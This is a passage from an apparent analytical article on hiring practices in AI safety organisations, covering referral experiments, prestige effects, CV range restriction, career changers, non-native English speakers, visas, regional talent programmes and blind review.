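An earlier experiment helps to explain this. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid 561 men in Kolkata more than a typical day's income to solve pattern puzzles. They then offered each man a fee to bring a male friend or relative who would be good at the task. Some men were offered a fixed fee, and others a fee that rose with the newcomer's score. The researchers guaranteed the full bonus before the newcomer started, so that the fee would affect only whom the men chose.

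Under the fixed fee, only 13% of men brought a colleague and 15% brought a relative. The largest performance-related fee made them about eight percentage points more likely to bring a colleague and about seven points less likely to bring a relative, which are big changes from those rates. Some men had evidently been bringing relatives as a favour to their families when the fee didn't depend on performance.

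The newcomers' average score didn't rise, however, because only the men who were themselves good at the puzzles found better people. Under the largest performance-related fee, a man who scored one standard deviation higher brought somebody who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Under a fixed fee, the referrer's own score made almost no difference. Beaman and Magruder also asked the men how many of four puzzles their friend would solve. The good solvers' forecasts had some predictive value, while the poor solvers' had almost none. Both groups were optimistic, and the average forecast was 3.5. The experiment couldn't rule out that the poor solvers also knew fewer able people.

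A safety organisation should give a referral more weight if the referrer is good at the job in question and has something to lose by being wrong. An excellent interpretability researcher may not know who would make a good head of operations. People in a small field have a reason to refer carefully, because bad referrals could hurt their reputation, but they also have strong reasons to help their friends, because a permanent job is worth a lot to a friend.

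### Why referred workers stay

The largest experiment on referrals mainly measured turnover. In *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2019), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues worked with an eastern European supermarket chain that randomly assigned its 238 stores to different referral schemes for 13 months. Some stores had no scheme, some invited referrals without paying, and the rest paid €50, €90 or €120. The top bonus was about 40% of a cashier's monthly pay after tax.

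Few people used the schemes. Even with the top bonus, only 5% of new hires were referrals, and the unpaid invitation produced none. But in any given month, referred workers were 45% less likely to leave than similar colleagues. They stayed longer even though managers had chosen the other workers much more selectively, hiring only about 20% of applicants without a referral compared with 97% of those with one.

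Some referred workers may have stayed because of the bonus, most of which was payable only if both they and their referrers remained for five months. After five months, the estimated difference was 28%, which could have been chance. Referred workers were also absent less often, but that difference could have been chance too. The chain didn't measure individual output, so nobody knows whether referred workers were better cashiers.

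Higher referral bonuses brought in more people, but those people were less likely to stay than people referred for smaller bonuses. Compared with other workers, those referred for €50 were 85% less likely to leave each month, while those referred for €120 were only 35% less likely. There were just 85 referred hires, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern is still relevant to Coefficient Giving and Pivotal, which also pay for successful referrals. Both assess the people referred, which should keep out the weakest, but a large payment may still attract many applicants whom the referrer hardly knows.

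Turnover was about 15% lower in the supermarket stores with a referral scheme, and it fell even where nobody made a referral. Workers who hadn't been referred, both new and existing, stayed longer, which accounted for about 95% of the savings. Surveys suggested that workers liked being asked to help with hiring. An AI safety organisation could ask its staff to help with an open hiring round and perhaps get the same effect without favouring their friends.

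### Where researchers trained and where they work

Prestige is easiest to study in universities, where anyone can count a researcher's papers. It is clearly correlated with getting hired there. *Why so Few, Still?*, an article about women of colour in academia, cites a study of 19,000 academics in three disciplines, in which a quarter of institutions had trained more than 70% of those on the tenure track.

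Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tested whether prestigious training led to more research. They compared matched groups among more than 2,400 computer scientists at 205 departments in the United States and Canada, using records from the five years before and after each person was hired. People who had trained at prestigious universities later received more citations but didn't publish more papers. People who worked at prestigious universities published more, wherever they had trained.

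*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) gives a likely reason why professors at prestigious universities publish more, based on data on 78,802 academics at 262 universities. Prestigious universities have more money for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors run larger groups, which produce more papers. Prestige made little difference to how much professors published without members of their group.

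A long publication list from a famous laboratory may partly reflect colleagues and computers that the candidate won't have at an eight-person non-profit. Citations are harder to interpret. Well-trained researchers may be cited more because their work is more important or because people pay more attention to it.

The differences in output are also small. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* covers six scientific and technical fields. By the middle of their careers, researchers at elite institutions had published an average of 21.8 papers, compared with 20.1 for those elsewhere, before adjusting for whom they worked with. If output followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite researcher would have published more than a randomly chosen researcher from elsewhere about 53% of the time. The gap in citations was much larger, at 494 for elite researchers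 and 305 for the others.

In *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, Shott (2022) found that archaeologists' output around the time they were first hired didn't distinguish those in higher-ranked programmes from those in lower-ranked ones. Shott attributes the differences that appeared later to advantages that build up over a career. Even then, many archaeologists in lower-ranked programmes had published more than many in higher-ranked ones.

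However, Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, conclude that elite universities pay well because they hire the academics whom the market values most. If so, a job at one of them is some evidence of ability, because people who understood the work hired that person after seeing what they could do. A past job at a leading AI company could be evidence of ability for the same reason, if the company hired the person for similar work.

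An organisation that employs many elite graduates isn't necessarily biased. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows how a high hiring bar can turn a small difference in average ability into a large difference in hiring rates. Suppose graduates of top universities are half a standard deviation better on average, and an employer that can measure ability perfectly sets a bar that one in 100 other graduates would clear. About 3.4 in 100 top-university graduates would clear it. Among those who cleared it, the two groups' average ability would differ by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The employer could therefore hire many elite graduates fairly, even though it would learn almost nothing about a finalist's ability from their university.

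### Why CVs seem to predict so little

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that impressive CVs did "a surprisingly bad job of predicting work test performance", which it graded blind. This is the field's best-known evidence against judging people by their credentials. But candidates took the tests only after "some basic screening". If that screened out applicants with the weakest CVs, CVs would seem to predict performance less well than they do across all applicants, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

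Ten imaginary applicants show why. The table ranks them by CV and by work test, with 10 the best.

| CV rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work test rank | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten applicants, the correlation between CV and work test scores is 0.87, so the CV is an excellent guide to test performance. If the employer tests only the four applicants with the best CVs, the correlation among those four is zero. The employer would conclude that CVs are useless, even though its CV screen had picked out the four best performers.

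Real CVs are much less accurate than that. If the correlation among all applicants were 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, it would fall to about 0.33 among the half with the best CVs and 0.23 among the best tenth. An employer that keeps the CV scores of everyone who applied can work backwards. If *r* is the correlation among the people it tested, and CV scores are *k* times as spread out among all applicants as among those tested, the correlation for all applicants is roughly

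*kr* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)).

For the best tenth, *k* is about 2.43, and the formula corrects 0.23 back to 0.5. It assumes that the employer screened on the CV score alone and that the relationship is the same for weak CVs as for strong ones.

Open Philanthropy published neither a correlation nor the share of applicants that its screening removed, so outsiders can't correct for that screening. Its experience is a good reason not to choose between finalists by their CVs, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy could have skipped the first screen, and it called CVs "valuable data" in the same statement. To find out whether it could have skipped the screen, it would have had to test some applicants with poor CVs.

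Range restriction also affects the studies of academics, because everyone in them had already won a faculty job. Someone from an obscure university may need an unusually good record to get one, so the effect of where people trained could look smaller among professors than among everyone who finished a PhD.

Predicting work test scores is also different from predicting job performance. A five-hour task can show how well someone writes or reasons about a new problem, but a CV may be better evidence that they can finish a two-year project. If test scores had a correlation of 0.5 with job performance and zero with CVs, the correlation between CVs and job performance could still be anything from −0.87 to 0.87. Only records of how people did in the job can narrow that range.

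### How far this applies to research

Most of these studies concern a weak form of referral, in which a worker names someone they know. This resembles a friend in AI safety getting a candidate past a first screen, and the findings suggest that such a candidate will be somewhat more reliable than a stranger but no better at the work. The findings are much less informative about a detailed reference from a research supervisor who watched the candidate for a year, which is the evidence that hiring managers in the field value most. Such a reference could be far more accurate, but nobody has measured whether it is.

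Lower turnover is probably worth less to a research organisation than to the supermarket. The supermarket lost about 60% of its store staff a year, so cutting departures by a tenth would keep six more people per 100 staff. An organisation that lost 10% a year would keep one more. But replacing a senior researcher costs far more than replacing a cashier, and may take months.

Referrals could raise average performance and still miss the best candidates, which would matter to research employers if a few people produce most of the valuable work. The recruiter who now declines most back-channel requests suspected as much. None of the experiments measured whether referrals find exceptional performers, and data entry leaves little room for them. The closest evidence is the patent data from the high-tech company, which favour referrals. But these data cover only people whom one company chose to hire,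 and a patent count may depend on which team someone joins.

### Records that safety organisations could keep

An employer could better judge whether referrals and prestigious backgrounds predict good work if it kept records before deciding whom to hire. For each referral, it could record who made it, whether they had worked with the candidate and for how long. For every candidate, including those it rejects, it could keep the CV, the work test scores and the number of hours staff spent on finding and assessing them. A year later, someone who doesn't know how each person was hired could assess a sample of their work. Managers shouldn't assess people they recommended, because they would be judging their own recommendations.

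A single organisation would need about 63 referred staff and 63 other staff to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups. At five hires a year, hiring that many people would take about 25 years.

Fellowships could get an answer much sooner. About a quarter of the applicants on mentors' lists for MATS's summer 2026 programme had a referee at an AI safety organisation. If the proportion is the same among fellows, about 160 of them would be enough to detect a difference of that size, and MATS planned for 120 that summer alone. MATS has already analysed which applicants mentors preferred. It would still need to have outsiders grade the fellows' final research and compare the grades with who their referees were and where they had studied.

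Like Beaman and Magruder, employers could also ask each referrer for a forecast, such as the chance that the candidate will be among the best third of recent hires after a year. They could check these forecasts later, and would soon notice a referrer who gives everyone a 90% chance.

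## How career changers and candidates outside the English-speaking world fare

Someone who has managed a hospital department for 15 years can point to former bosses, promotions and finished projects. But few AI safety employers will know the bosses or be able to tell how hard the promotions were to earn. A candidate who built the same record while working in Portuguese or Russian has this problem too, and may also need a visa.

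### Experienced professionals who try to enter the field

The two career changers who had asked organisations about operations hiring held 25 more interviews in 2026, with 18 professionals making serious efforts to enter AI safety and seven people who ran organisations in the field or matched candidates with jobs. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and education. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move, and 13 people called it the most complicated career change they had ever made.

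Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after the first article, which had described the route into the field as unreliable. People who had entered it easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had already found work from those still looking. The interviews therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates said they didn't know which signals employers wanted. One person who matched candidates with jobs had to screen for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but nobody had defined these. A candidate with ten years in product work was told to show initiative by building something, but couldn't find anyone who knew what kind of project would count.

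The screening questions about events and vocabulary mostly measured how long a person had been around the community. Four interviewees said the field's job titles didn't match those used elsewhere, so a specialist could search a job board and miss a suitable post.

Employers can also hold mistaken beliefs about whole professions. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in American government, wrote that several people in AI safety had told them that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound. The specialist replied that public health staff often have to act on completely new problems without enough information or money.

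One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. They would have expected a less demanding process for a higher post in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and work tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to assess candidates for the job, some of whom relied heavily on questions written by AI.

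Seven of the professionals thought employers were very cautious, and some said employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire. They contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks in grantmaking. Caution can be reasonable when a bad hire could damage a small organisation, but leaving a post empty also loses time. If an organisation expects the most important decisions about AI to come within three years, an eight-month search for a manager uses up more than a fifth of the time in which that manager could have helped.

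Rejected candidates rarely learned why. Employers' feedback was sometimes so cautious that candidates couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their skills badly or had just been unlucky. At least one organisation had tried sending general comments to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes much less work than writing to each person.

Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify the effort. One said "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five had put their energy into their own projects or companies. Nobody tested whether those who gave up could have done the jobs they wanted. Some surely couldn't have, since employers also described candidates with impressive CVs who did badly in trials. But candidates who get no feedback can't tell whether they could do the job, so able ones may give up too.

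One interviewee pointed to the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme, as a possible model. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of basic skills such as writing and analysing a problem. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but several organisations could agree to accept the same test.

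### The argument that able applicants lack context

The adviser who guessed that 30–50% of jobs in the movement bypass open rounds has a more sympathetic explanation of why employers reject skilled newcomers. He says many of them lack context. He met a highly skilled professional who had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and couldn't understand why they had failed at the first stage. After going to an effective altruism conference, they told him, "Oh, I get it now."

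He uses "context" to mean familiarity with ideas such as takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It also includes knowing which organisations do what, who the influential writers are, and why some AI safety groups now keep their distance from effective altruism. He recommends reading, volunteering and attending conferences, and thinks people can learn the basics fairly quickly.

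He expects context to matter less in experimental technical research, information security, communications and operations, and more in broad strategy, theoretical research, management, and raising money from the field's own funders. An accountant can keep the books without a view on takeoff speed, but someone deciding which research an organisation should stop needs to understand the arguments for that research.

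One problem with the advice is that newcomers may need context to get more of it. A hardware engineer who had spent five to 15 hours a week for two years trying to move into AI safety replied that lack of context had hurt most at the beginning. Careers advisers and conference organisers had also expected applicants to know a good deal already. The engineer didn't object to this, but wanted organisers to say so, for example by telling people to take an introductory course first.

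### Mistaking missing context for missing commitment

After the first set of 2026 interviews, the interviewers concluded that few organisations separated context from mission commitment when hiring. A nurse can be very worried about AI without ever having heard of LessWrong, while someone who has socialised in the field for years may know all the vocabulary but care mainly about having an interesting career.

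In its summer 2026 application, MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety for the right reasons. It asked for a ranking of AI risks, a list of activities, and how long applicants had been involved. None of these measures motives, because the ranking tests agreement and the other two measure exposure to the field.

Years spent in AI safety only weakly predicted whether MATS mentors ranked an applicant. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, choosing the one with more years in the field would identify the ranked applicant about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is mildly encouraging for newcomers, though only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave an answer that MATS could use. In its analysis, MATS suggests replacing the list of activities with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed.

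A manager at a small AI governance group said he doesn't mind whether candidates know the field's people, events or jargon, but he wants them to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about how soon very capable AI might arrive. For example, he expects them to understand the idea of fast AI development, but not necessarily to know the phrase "takeoff speed". An interviewer can test for this understanding by explaining an unfamiliar term and seeing how the candidate reasons about the idea. This method doesn't favour candidates who already know the jargon, though it still favours those who agree with the manager about the risk.

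Managers in the first set of interviews disagreed about whether to prioritize commitment or professional skill. Some chose commitment, because a new employee can learn the context on the job but is unlikely to start caring. Others chose skill and thought the job market already selected for commitment, since few people would accept the field's pay and insecurity without it. That argument is weaker at an AI company, where the pay is high. Nobody has compared how the two kinds of hire turned out.

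### How much context senior jobs need

The best reply to complaints about insularity is that senior posts may require knowledge that takes outsiders a long time to learn. An Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that a background in venture capital or quantitative finance could make someone a very good grantmaker. But such a person might still have to learn the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies for reducing AI risk and who else was funding what, which could take much longer than learning the basic ideas.

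The person who doubted that newcomers can learn enough within weeks also saw a problem with hiring specialists who understand little about strategy. Their employer may have to limit how far they are promoted, which could make the working relationship awkward, and another organisation might later hire them for a job that does need that understanding. He thought that people in the field held wildly different views of the world, and that anyone who had learned these views from a short summary would only think they understood them.

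The senior hire who picked up enough context within weeks is evidence on the other side. But that job involved working with outside institutions, so the newcomer probably already knew the hardest part. The same interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without research experience, and another thought seniority mattered more because context takes only weeks to learn.

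An employer can decide whether a particular job requires prior knowledge of AI safety by listing the decisions the person will make in the first six months. If most of them concern budgets, staff or officials, the employer could hire for experience and teach the rest. If the person will choose research directions from the first week, the employer has a good reason to want someone who already knows the field's arguments.

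For senior jobs that need a lot of context, the adviser thinks many managers will often prefer a less experienced insider, because they don't want to argue about which risks matter with a newcomer who may be older than they are. He expects them to assume that older people change their minds less easily. He thinks this is probably true on average, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a particular person. An interviewer could instead give the candidate a strong argument against something they have just said and watch how they respond.

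One commenter complained that young people in effective altruism often stereotyped older ones as closed-minded. Another, who had just turned 50 and worked in the field, hadn't experienced this. They had to learn how younger colleagues communicated, but found it no harder than any other change of field.

### A score that discounts outside experience

When MATS scored applicants for empirical research in summer 2026, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS says it also adjusted the research score for the relevance of an applicant's experience. According to the analyses of that round, directly relevant experience kept its full value, while experience in a neighbouring area counted for 85% of its value and distant experience for 60%.

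| Experience | Research skills multiplied by | Total for someone who scores 80 out of 100 on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 80 |
| Neighbouring | 0.85 | 74 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 64 |

On an illustrative scale of 100, an applicant from a distant field would need 87.5 on everything to match a directly experienced applicant with 70. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors, so without the adjustment, many career changers near the cut-off could have gone through.

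Some discount makes sense for a 12-week research fellowship, which leaves little time to learn a new subject. How large it should be depends on how well people from distant fields do in the program. MATS could test this by admitting a few applicants who would otherwise narrowly miss the cut-off because of the multiplier.

### Few figures on nationality or language

No AI safety employer or fellowship appears to have published success rates by nationality or first language. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks down results by gender and race but not by country. The closest figures come from Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, where people who needed a US visa made up about 40% of applicants and 30% of the top 58.

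In a 2023 survey, 91 people looking for work in effective altruism described what was holding them back. Immigration problems or perceived discrimination against their country or region came up 11 times, as often as age and slightly less often than competition for jobs. The survey covered other causes as well as AI safety. It didn't collect respondents' nationalities, so the results don't show what share of the people affected by these problems mentioned them.

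### Reasoning in a second language

*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* (2026) gives the most detailed first-hand account of entering the field after working in another language. Its author spent 15 years as an editor in Russian-language media, now lives in the United States, and presents the account as one person's experience.

Some candidates from outside the English-speaking world could read and write English but had not grown up arguing in it in public. AI safety has its own style of argument, in which writers list their assumptions and state how confident they are in each claim. The author values this style but thinks people mistake it for rationality itself. In some intellectual traditions, writers show authority by presenting a confident synthesis, and a reader used to explicit hedging may conclude that they reason badly.

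Employers can fairly demand good English for some jobs. A policy analyst who writes to British ministers has to write it well, and a researcher has to follow technical arguments in it. It is less clear that a work test should reward hedging in the expected style. A grader could mark the conclusion and its evidence first, and style only if the job requires it.

Time limits can add to the disadvantage. Suppose a candidate reads and writes 30% more slowly in English than in their first language. In a five-hour test, they would get through about as much as in three and a half hours in their first language. They would presumably still be slower in the job, but a month to write a report leaves more room to make up the time than an afternoon does.

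The Russian-speaking author thinks mid-career foreigners face several obstacles at once, so a programme that removes only one often fails to help them. For example, if people had to find time for unpaid work, learn the field's customs, make contacts and get a visa, with an independent 50% chance of managing each, about 6% would manage all four. Removing one obstacle would raise that to 12.5%. The author is right that most people would still fail, but a programme that doubled the number who succeed would be worth running.

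The author says candidates can partly make up for an unfamiliar degree by publishing a small, careful piece of work, such as the author's own tests of AI systems. Building a network from a distance is much harder for one person, so the author wants organisations to focus on this by providing online reading groups, office hours and mentors for people outside the main cities.

### Whether AI writing tools narrow the gap

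AI tools can now make awkward English fluent at almost no cost. This should help people whose ideas are better than their prose, unless employers penalise them for using the tools.

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* describes a hiring process in which about 60% of applicants relied on AI-generated text in their essays. Human screeners rated these applicants lower than an algorithm did, although the official criteria did not cover AI use.

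MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* examined applications for summer 2026. A detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of the 2,104 applicants whose writing it could check. One question asked applicants to explain how they had ordered the main AI risks. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers to it were flagged as AI-generated, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers were classified as human. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications. MATS couldn't tell whether the scoring had penalised AI text or the flagged answers were worse.

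MATS warns that AI-detection programs are especially likely to misjudge non-native English speakers who use AI to edit their writing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have AI write their answers, and another 300 write their own but have AI correct the English. If the program flags 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, an employer that rejects everyone flagged will lose 270 applicants, including 90 honest ones, many of them foreign.

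MATS's analysis recommends a clearer policy on AI use, which would at least give everyone the same rules. An employer could let candidates use AI to correct their language but not to produce ideas, then ask them to defend their answers in a short call. The call would identify candidates who can't explain what they submitted, although some may struggle because they are speaking in a second language.

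None of this work compares native and non-native speakers before and after AI tools became common, so it is unknown whether the tools have narrowed the gap in AI safety hiring.

### Visas and citizenship

A good candidate who needs a US work visa can pass every hiring test and still be unable to take the job. The H-1B is the largest temporary US work visa for foreign professionals, according to the Hoover Institution. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year and reserves 20,000 of those for people with a graduate degree from a US university. In the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, employers submitted 1.8 million registrations, and about one in five led to an approved visa petition.

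At those odds, an employer that entered the same candidate three years in a row would have roughly an even chance of being able to hire them, assuming each year's draw were independent. Few employers could keep a post open that long. Some non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so the lottery matters more to AI companies. A large company may have a foreign office where the candidate can work in the meantime.

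Employers can tell candidates what permission to work a job requires. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account by Ávila from about 2024, lists 18 rejections from jobs and internships, 12 of them in effective altruism. Ávila complained that application forms asked where people could legally work without saying what the employer needed. Candidates wanted to know whether a job required citizenship, whether permanent residence or a temporary permit was enough, and whether the employer would sponsor a visa or allow remote work. Answering these questions in the advert saves ineligible applicants several hours each, and may encourage others who had wrongly assumed they couldn't apply.

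Nationality can also influence officials who are supposed to judge the job and the worker. According to MIT News, Rissing and Castilla found that officials reviewing applications for US work authorisation rejected those for Latin Americans more often. The pattern disappeared in the roughly 13% of cases where officials audited the application using detailed supporting documents. Audited cases may have differed in other ways, but the result resembles Aigner and Cain's model, in which employers rely less on someone's group when they have better evidence about the person.

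Fellowships can get around some visa problems by offering a second location. MATS's *Summer 2025* page says fellows who can't get a US visa will probably be able to work from London, and that remote work depends mainly on the mentor. Someone who can't enter the US or Britain would need a mentor willing to work online, and would miss the daily contact with other researchers that MATS considers a core part of the programme.

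### Trials, conferences and unpaid work

An in-person trial such as METR's lasts about two days. A candidate in San Francisco would need two days' leave to attend, while a candidate in Nairobi may need a visa, a long flight and most of a week. Paying for the trial helps, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a visa. The employer could hold the trial online for people who can't travel, but would then learn less about how they work with the team.

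Conferences, where many people make the contacts that later lead to a job, have the same problem. The Russian-speaking author points out that people watching a livestream get the talks, which are often easy to find afterwards, but miss the conversations in the corridor. Organisers sometimes offer travel grants, but the author thinks these are easier for students to use than for people with jobs and families.

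Root's *How visa laws hamper development work* describes the same obstacle in international development, where visas make it harder for people from poorer countries to attend events and find jobs. A microbiologist in Nigeria who hoped to attend an effective altruism event said they couldn't apply for a visa without some prospect of funding. By the time a grant arrives, it may be too late to get the visa.

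Unpaid work favours people with savings in any country, but the same flight or month without pay takes far more of a Nigerian salary than of a British one. Three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 said they could afford the career change but knew others who couldn't. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. One who had made the change still found the grants hard to understand from outside.

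The largest fellowships now pay well. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 programme $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, which removes most of the financial barrier for people who get in. It doesn't pay for the months they may have spent preparing, and someone with children or a mortgage may be unable to leave home for 12 weeks regardless of the pay.

The Russian-speaking author would like organisations to offer short, paid, part-time tasks with a definite product, such as a test of an AI model or a translation with notes on ideas that don't translate directly. The employer would get the finished work and some evidence about the candidate, who could keep their current job. These tasks are much like paid work tests, except that the employer needs the result. Setting and checking them takes staff time, which small organisations say they lack.

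### What regional programmes have achieved

Some organisers are building networks where people already live. Their results look promising but are based on small numbers, and most are reported by organisations seeking funding.

| Programme | Scale | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | More than 250 people in its online group | At least 5 in full-time AI safety jobs, 20 in outside fellowships or training |
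| Condor Camp South Africa, November 2024 | 24 participants | About 8 applied for entry-level positions, about 2 reached later stages |
| Bogotá hackathon hub, 2026 | 33 attended, 25 submitted a report | 4 of 13 awards among 216 entries |
| Mexican hackathon hubs, 2026 | 14 projects | 1 project continued into a fellowship |

The Buenos Aires hub, BAISH, is the largest in Latin America. According to its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, it has run courses for more than 80 people, and its research scholarship took six people in 2025 and has places for 15 in the next round. BAISH also reports five job placements among its members, including directors of the hub, at organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships. It says it was "instrumental" in these placements but doesn't estimate how many would have happened anyway. Eight of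 the places it lists with outside organisations were on one training programme, ML4Good, so not all of them were close to a job.

BAISH, in Buenos Aires, asks participants in its research workshop to have "a good level of English". They discuss recent papers, and most of the field's papers are in English, so people who avoid travelling abroad by joining a local programme still need the language.

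The figures for Condor Camp South Africa come from a project report on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects. Everyone who applied for a position passed the first screen, which suggests that the participants were credible candidates, but few got much further. In the report, positions include fellowships.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* describes a weekend event where most participants had never done AI safety research. A political scientist with no technical background organised the hub in six weeks of spare time, and it received 179 applications. Four of the hub's 11 projects finished in the top 10% of all 216 entries, where chance would have put about one. The hub's awards look more impressive than its rankings because the organisers reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America.

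The other hubs were less successful. New Delhi submitted the most projects, 21, but only two reached the top fifth. Bogotá may have had stronger participants to choose from, or benefited from having expert mentors present all weekend. Its organiser thought the main constraint was their own unpaid time rather than talent or money, since the hub cost about $104 per participant. They were seeking funding to do the work full-time.

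*Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that one of the hubs' entries placed in the top fifth and that Apart accepted another project into its fellowship. A hackathon can show that a region has able people, but most of them will still need months of supervised work before they are employable.

African programmes provide some of this. The ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists a $12,000 stipend and money for conference travel for each fellow. It reports that earlier participants have joined top fellowships and leading governance organisations, but gives no numbers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a research fellowship in Cape Town run with AI Safety South Africa. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal for a later round, put the cost at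 about $20,500 per fellow and presented Cape Town partly as a base for researchers who couldn't get visas elsewhere.

Impact Academy instead placed people from anywhere in the world with established organisations. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes three to six months of paid, in-person research, with a possible job afterwards. Fellows get a supervisor whose opinion other employers trust, which a new local hub can't easily provide.

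When people take positions abroad, their home region can be left with no one to teach the next group. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), by a Brazilian researcher, reports that two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The field is growing in Buenos Aires, but the region still has no permanent laboratory for technical safety research, and most of the people it trains go elsewhere. The author estimates that Coefficient Giving has spent roughly $800,000 building the field in Latin America, and thinks this dependence on one foreign funder makes local institutions wary and financially fragile.

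Good work from these regions may also go unread. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, the founder of AI Safety Nigeria argues that African work is largely invisible to the wider field. If so, the common advice to publish something helps African candidates less than it helps people whose friends will pass their work on to an employer.

### The shortage of Mandarin speakers and European citizens

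Coming from outside the English-speaking world can also be an advantage. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had trouble finding people who speak Mandarin and European citizens with AI context, as well as people with policy experience and great chiefs of staff. Barnes doesn't say how many leaders named each group or what jobs they had in mind.

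The survey's phrase "with AI context", applied to the Europeans, may explain how there can be a shortage despite so many frustrated applicants. Suppose 5% of 670 applicants speak Mandarin well enough for a job, 5% have enough AI context, and the two are independent. The employer would have more than 30 applicants with each qualification but, on average, fewer than two with both.

An employer in this position could train someone who has one of the two. An insider would need years to learn professional Mandarin, and can't get a European passport by studying. Even if the sceptics are right that context takes much longer than a few weeks to learn, a Mandarin speaker with policy experience could probably learn it sooner than an insider could learn Mandarin. Employers who insist on both may be turning away the candidates who could end the shortage most quickly.

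Many Mandarin speakers grew up in Britain or the United States. A Chinese citizen may speak perfect Mandarin but be ineligible for a government post that requires British or American nationality. A European citizen may also be ineligible for that post, but be one of the few people who can take a similar job in Europe.

Some technical research also depends on knowing another language. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes MiJaBench, a set of English and Portuguese tests built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. The tests showed that whether an AI model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. Safeguards often work less well in languages other than English, and a researcher who speaks only English would struggle to find where they fail.

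## What hiding names and backgrounds changes

An applicant living in Rome has sent about 70 applications to effective altruist organisations since 2019 and had about three first-round interviews. In *The Curse of Not Being Seen*, the applicant accepts that weak applications may explain the result. But they suspect that distance mattered too, because almost nobody on the hiring side had met them or knew their referees. They propose blind review, in which graders can't see a candidate's name, background or connections. Employers would mark a short anonymous task first and open the full CV only after drawing up a shortlist.

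### How a blind round works

Some organisations in and around AI safety already do much of this. By 2021, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had mostly stopped asking for cover letters because the way applicants laid them out made them hard to anonymise. Applicants instead typed an answer into a form, which can show graders the answer without the name. After some basic screening, applicants took a paid work test, which staff marked blind. Generally, only those who met a standard set in advance went on to the next round.

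A preset standard stops graders from lowering the bar when they learn that someone they like has just missed it. Such a standard works only if the employer knows how hard the test is, since a test that is too hard would eliminate everyone. Open Philanthropy paid people to try its tests before applicants took them, and sometimes went through several versions of one test in a year.

Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* (Townsend, 2023) is the most detailed public account of a blind hiring round. It describes how the charity, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective causes, chose a research communicator from about 145 applicants.

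| Stage | Candidates | What graders saw |
|---|---|---|
| Short written answers | 145 | Anonymous answers, one question at a time |
| CV rating | About 40 | CVs, scored from 1 to 7 for relevant experience |
| Two-hour work test | 24 | Anonymous answers, filed under an application number |
| Work trial, 11 hours in total | 5 | Test answers, plus meetings with the candidate |
| Interview and references | 2 | The candidate and their referees |

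Reviewers scored each answer separately. When a grader reads one person's answers together, a strong first answer can raise the mark for a weak second one. All the reviewers thought that separating the answers had improved their marking. CVs counted for less than the written answers. CV scores tended to agree with later test results, but Townsend recalls plenty of exceptions in both directions.

The charity's process was only partly blind. After adding up the scores, staff looked at some applications as a whole and sometimes gave extra weight to people whose backgrounds were rare on the team. Candidates first spoke to staff at the work trial.

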